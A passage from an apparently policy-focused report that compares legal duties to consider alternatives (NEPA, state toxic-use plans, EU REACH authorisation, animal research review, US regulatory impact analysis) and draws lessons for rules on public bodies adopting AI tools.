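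Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether the plans made a difference by comparing changes in releases at regulated plants with changes at plants in states without these laws, using data on more than 31,000 plants. Regulated plants cut their releases more, by roughly 30%, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The difference was no longer detectable once a programme was more than about six years old. One plausible reason is that the first round of plans had already found the cheapest reductions.

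This is the strongest study of this kind of duty, and it suggests that making people look for alternatives can reduce harm even when they are free to ignore what they find. A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes, and also found strong evidence that the programmes could affect releases. Many of them offered advice or incentives without requiring a plan, so the study supports Bennear's result only in a general way.

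The main weakness is the data. Plants report their own releases to a national inventory, and an earlier version of the second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that reported releases may rise or fall with how well regulators can check them. A plant also stops reporting a chemical once it uses less than a set amount, so a small cut in use can look like the end of all releases. Bennear later estimated that this might account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The states that passed these laws may also have already cared more about pollution, and their factories may have been under pressure from neighbours and other regulators.

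The chance to save money probably helped as well. Firms pay for the solvent that evaporates from their factories, so a manager who has to measure the loss has a reason to stop it. An AI rule could benefit from the same incentive only where the non-AI option is cheaper.

### Chemicals that need permission in Europe

The EU went further with REACH, its main law on chemicals, under which a firm's permission to use a substance can depend on an analysis of alternatives. Once the EU puts a dangerous substance on the list for authorisation, nobody may use it after a set date without permission. If a firm can't show that it adequately controls the risk, the European Commission may grant permission only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and "there are no suitable alternative substances or technologies". The firm writes the analysis, and expert committees at the European Chemicals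 Agency review it before the Commission decides. Each permission has a review date, often after seven or twelve years.

The condition has legal force, as *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16) showed in 2019. In 2016 the Commission had authorised a yellow and a red pigment, both containing lead and chromium, for use in paints and plastics. Sweden objected that substitutes were on the market. The Commission tried to meet the objection by limiting the authorisation to customers who needed the pigments' performance and requiring them to report on possible substitutes. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation. It held that the Commission must determine whether a suitable alternative exists before it decides, and must refuse authorisation if more than negligible doubt remains.

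In the exam hall example, the board could use face matching without a trial only if the candidate had to prove that ID checks worked as well. REACH puts the burden of proof on the applicant, and any doubt counts against the applicant. The alternative also has to be only "suitable", not equally effective, so a substitute is not ruled out just because it performs slightly worse.

The pigments case did less to protect people. The Commission appealed, and in 2021 the Court of Justice upheld the ruling on alternatives but left the authorisation in force until the Commission decided again. Customers could therefore keep using the pigments more than four years after the Commission had unlawfully authorised them. In 2023 the same court annulled much of another authorisation, for chromium trioxide, after a challenge by the European Parliament, and again allowed a transition period.

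It is harder to say whether authorisation has reduced harm. The European Chemicals Agency has reported that the volume of the listed substances on the EU market fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2021. The rule covers the whole EU, so there is no comparison group, and some of these chemicals were already in decline. Some firms may have moved production abroad, and others may have switched to closely related substances with similar dangers, which chemists call regrettable substitution. The figures also combine the effect of the alternatives condition with that of the listing, after which firms know they will need expensive permission.

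The method is slow and demanding for regulators too. The EU received so many applications for chromium compounds that it began work on general limits to replace case-by-case authorisation of those compounds.

### Searching for alternatives to animal experiments

Scientists have discussed alternatives to animal experiments since at least 1959, when William Russell and Rex Burch proposed the three Rs: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine the procedures to cause less suffering. US regulations under the Animal Welfare Act require researchers to consider alternatives to any procedure likely to cause more than momentary or slight pain or distress, and to describe in writing the methods and sources they used to establish that none was available. A committee at the researcher's institution must review this before the work can begin. EU law is stricter on paper, because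 Directive 2010/63 bans a procedure if EU legislation recognises a way of getting the result without live animals.

In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog asked 50 American university committees for the last three proposals on animal behaviour each had reviewed, 150 in all. They removed identifying details and sent each proposal to another of the 50 committees. The two committees agreed on whether to approve a proposal about as often as chance would predict. If approval depends this much on which committee reads a proposal, it can't be good evidence that the researcher looked hard for an alternative. However, the study covered the whole review, not just the search for alternatives, and the second committee knew its decision had no consequences, which may have made it stricter.

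In 2005 the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Act, reported that some committees were not effectively monitoring researchers' consideration of alternatives. Inspectors had repeatedly found that researchers had not done or documented an adequate search for alternatives. The inspector general's auditors checked whether the paperwork existed and met the rule. Nobody then repeated the searches to see how often they had missed a usable alternative, so the audits don't show how many animals a better search would have spared.

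The committees' membership is part of the problem. In 2012, Lawrence Hansen and colleagues found that, on average, about two thirds of committee members at leading American research institutions did animal research themselves. These members know the methods, which an outsider may not, but they share the habits of the researchers they review and will one day need those colleagues' approval. A council would have much the same difficulty if its digital team judged the team's own repair tool.

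The clearest replacements have come from official bodies approving an alternative for all companies to use. Regulators used to require chemical companies to test skin irritation on rabbits. Scientists developed a test on reconstructed human skin, official bodies checked that it gave reliable results, and the international guidelines accepted it. EU rules then made the non-animal test the normal method, so individual companies no longer had to search for an alternative. One well-tested, centrally approved alternative can achieve more than thousands of separate literature searches. Public bodies that buy similar AI tools could likewise share trials of simple alternatives.

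### Alternatives to new regulations

Since 1981, American officials who write regulations have had to compare options. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, an agency planning a major rule must assess the costs and benefits of the "available regulatory alternatives, including the alternative of not regulating." The agency sends its analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget. The regulatory affairs office may return the rule for more work.

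In *Assessing Regulatory Impact Analyses* (2000), Robert Hahn and colleagues checked compliance in the analyses of 48 major health, safety and environmental rules from 1996 to 1999. Agencies discussed no alternatives in 27% of cases and quantified both the costs and the benefits of alternatives in only 31%, even though economists wrote the analyses and a White House office reviewed them. The short answers in the British register look less unusual by comparison.

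The study is old, and it counts what an analysis contains, so it doesn't show whether a better analysis would have led to a better rule. Sometimes a better analysis couldn't have helped, because Congress had already told the agency what to do. Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall examined that question more directly in 2012, using 109 major rules from the previous decade. They found no relationship between how much information an analysis contained and the rule's net benefits, meaning its benefits minus its costs. Politics seemed to matter more, since rules that attracted little controversy tended to have higher net benefits. But the benefit estimates came from the same agency analyses that the researchers were evaluating.

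Case studies are more encouraging. In *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997), Richard Morgenstern collected accounts of 12 Environmental Protection Agency rules and concluded that analysis had helped improve each of them. Many of the contributors had worked on the analyses, and 12 rules chosen for a book may not be typical.

Christopher Carrigan and Shapiro argue that the analysis has grown too complex and often comes too late. By the time economists finish it, the agency has usually settled on its preferred rule and uses the analysis to defend it. Carrigan and Shapiro recommend doing rough calculations earlier and covering more options. This would suit a council well. An afternoon spent estimating the cost of four ways to sort repair requests could be more useful than a long report on the one it has already chosen.

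### How the designs compare

| Duty | Who judges the analysis | Can a bad answer stop the project? | Are results measured afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental review | The agency itself; courts if someone sues | Sometimes, usually only until the agency repairs the analysis | Not routinely |
| State plans for toxic chemicals | The plant; in Massachusetts a certified planner | No | Yes, yearly reports of releases |
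| EU authorisation of chemicals | Expert committees, the Commission, then the courts | Yes | Partly, through market volumes and reviews of each permission |
| US animal research | A committee at the same institution; government inspectors | Yes | Animals counted, but not the quality of the search |
| US regulatory analysis | A White House office | In principle, by sending the rule back | Only now and then |

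The duty with the best evidence behind it only requires plants to write a plan and can't stop anything, yet plants under it cut their releases more than plants that were not. This doesn't mean that the power to refuse is useless. Bennear could find the effect because each plant reported its releases every year and some states had no such law. NEPA may have an effect of the same size that nobody can detect, since GAO found that even the number of most analyses under the Act is not readily available across the government. The preprint *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis* notes that few studies test whether projects would have turned out differently without the review's assessment of cumulative effects.

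Formal power to refuse makes little difference by itself either. Animal research committees can reject any proposal, but most of their members are colleagues of the applicant. REACH is stricter because outsiders judge the analysis and the applicant loses if the evidence is doubtful. Sweden was also willing to sue when the Commission gave the applicant the benefit of the doubt.

Most AI rules resemble NEPA, but without the lawsuits. In Canada, Australia and Britain, the department that writes the analysis also mostly judges it, and no department loses permission to deploy a system because its answer on alternatives is weak. The US memo lets the agency's own AI chief waive the assessment. The necessity test in European data protection law is as strict as REACH, but regulators seldom see the analysis in advance. Under REACH, a chemical company must submit its case before it can go on using a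 listed substance.

AI rules also share a weakness with NEPA, in that an agency can avoid comparing alternatives by placing its project in a lighter category. The American memo's "high-impact" label allows this, and so does any preliminary check that lets a team decide it needs no DPIA.

None of the AI rules has an equivalent of the toxic release inventory. Governments count AI tools and sometimes publish descriptions of them, but they don't collect a yearly figure for harm that could be used to compare departments with and without the duty. A single figure like pounds of chemical would be hard to find for tools as different as a fraud score and a chat assistant, but it is easier within one kind of use. For example, every welfare office, whether or not it used AI, could report how many people it investigated and how many of them had done nothing wrong.

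### Where AI differs

An AI system changes much faster than a dam or a land use plan. Ruple and Capone found that the plans they studied took an average of 2,252 days, more than six years, from the first notice to the final decision. A department that took six years to compare a language model with its existing process would be assessing a product that the supplier had long since replaced. Hurrying the draft may also make the whole process longer. Three of the 16 land plans needed extra analysis after the draft. Officials had written those drafts about 443 days faster than the others, but the plans took about 363 days longer overall. Three cases are weak evidence at most.

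The better lesson may be to make the comparison short and repeat it. REACH sets a review date for each permission, when the firm has to look at alternatives again. Repeating the comparison makes even more sense for AI, where the answer can change within a year if a better model outperforms the clerk or a cheap new form makes the model unnecessary.

A dam is also nearly permanent, which is why environmental law puts so much weight on analysis beforehand. An organisation can switch off an AI tool in a day, as Amsterdam did after its pilot, so a small trial with a firm end date can replace part of that analysis. This works only while the old process still exists, because switching the tool off becomes expensive once a council has dismissed the clerks who sorted repair requests and signed a five-year contract.

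The environmental alternatives that mattered in the cases above often came from outsiders. Campaigners proposed the Pilot Knob option and the one that the Hoover Dam team had to study again. They could do so because NEPA lets the public read a draft before the decision, and because the groups had staff who knew the area. AI rules rarely provide a draft, though Oakland's hearings on surveillance technology are an exception. Tenants and benefit claimants also seldom have an organisation with the time and expertise to design an alternative.

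A council that licenses an AI tool from a supplier may not know what data the supplier trained it on or how it fails, whereas the Bureau of Land Management knows its own land and a factory knows which solvents it buys. The council may therefore be able to describe the alternative better than the tool. The supplier has the missing information, so an obvious remedy is to make the supplier do the analysis.

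REACH lets a manufacturer apply on behalf of its customers, as the pigment company did, which spares hundreds of small firms from writing their own case. But that one application covered many uses, some of which had a workable substitute, and the Commission tried to leave customers to work out which ones. An AI supplier's analysis would be open to the same objection. It could show that the tool beats a typical queue of repair requests, but only the council knows that its tenants' form has no question about heating.
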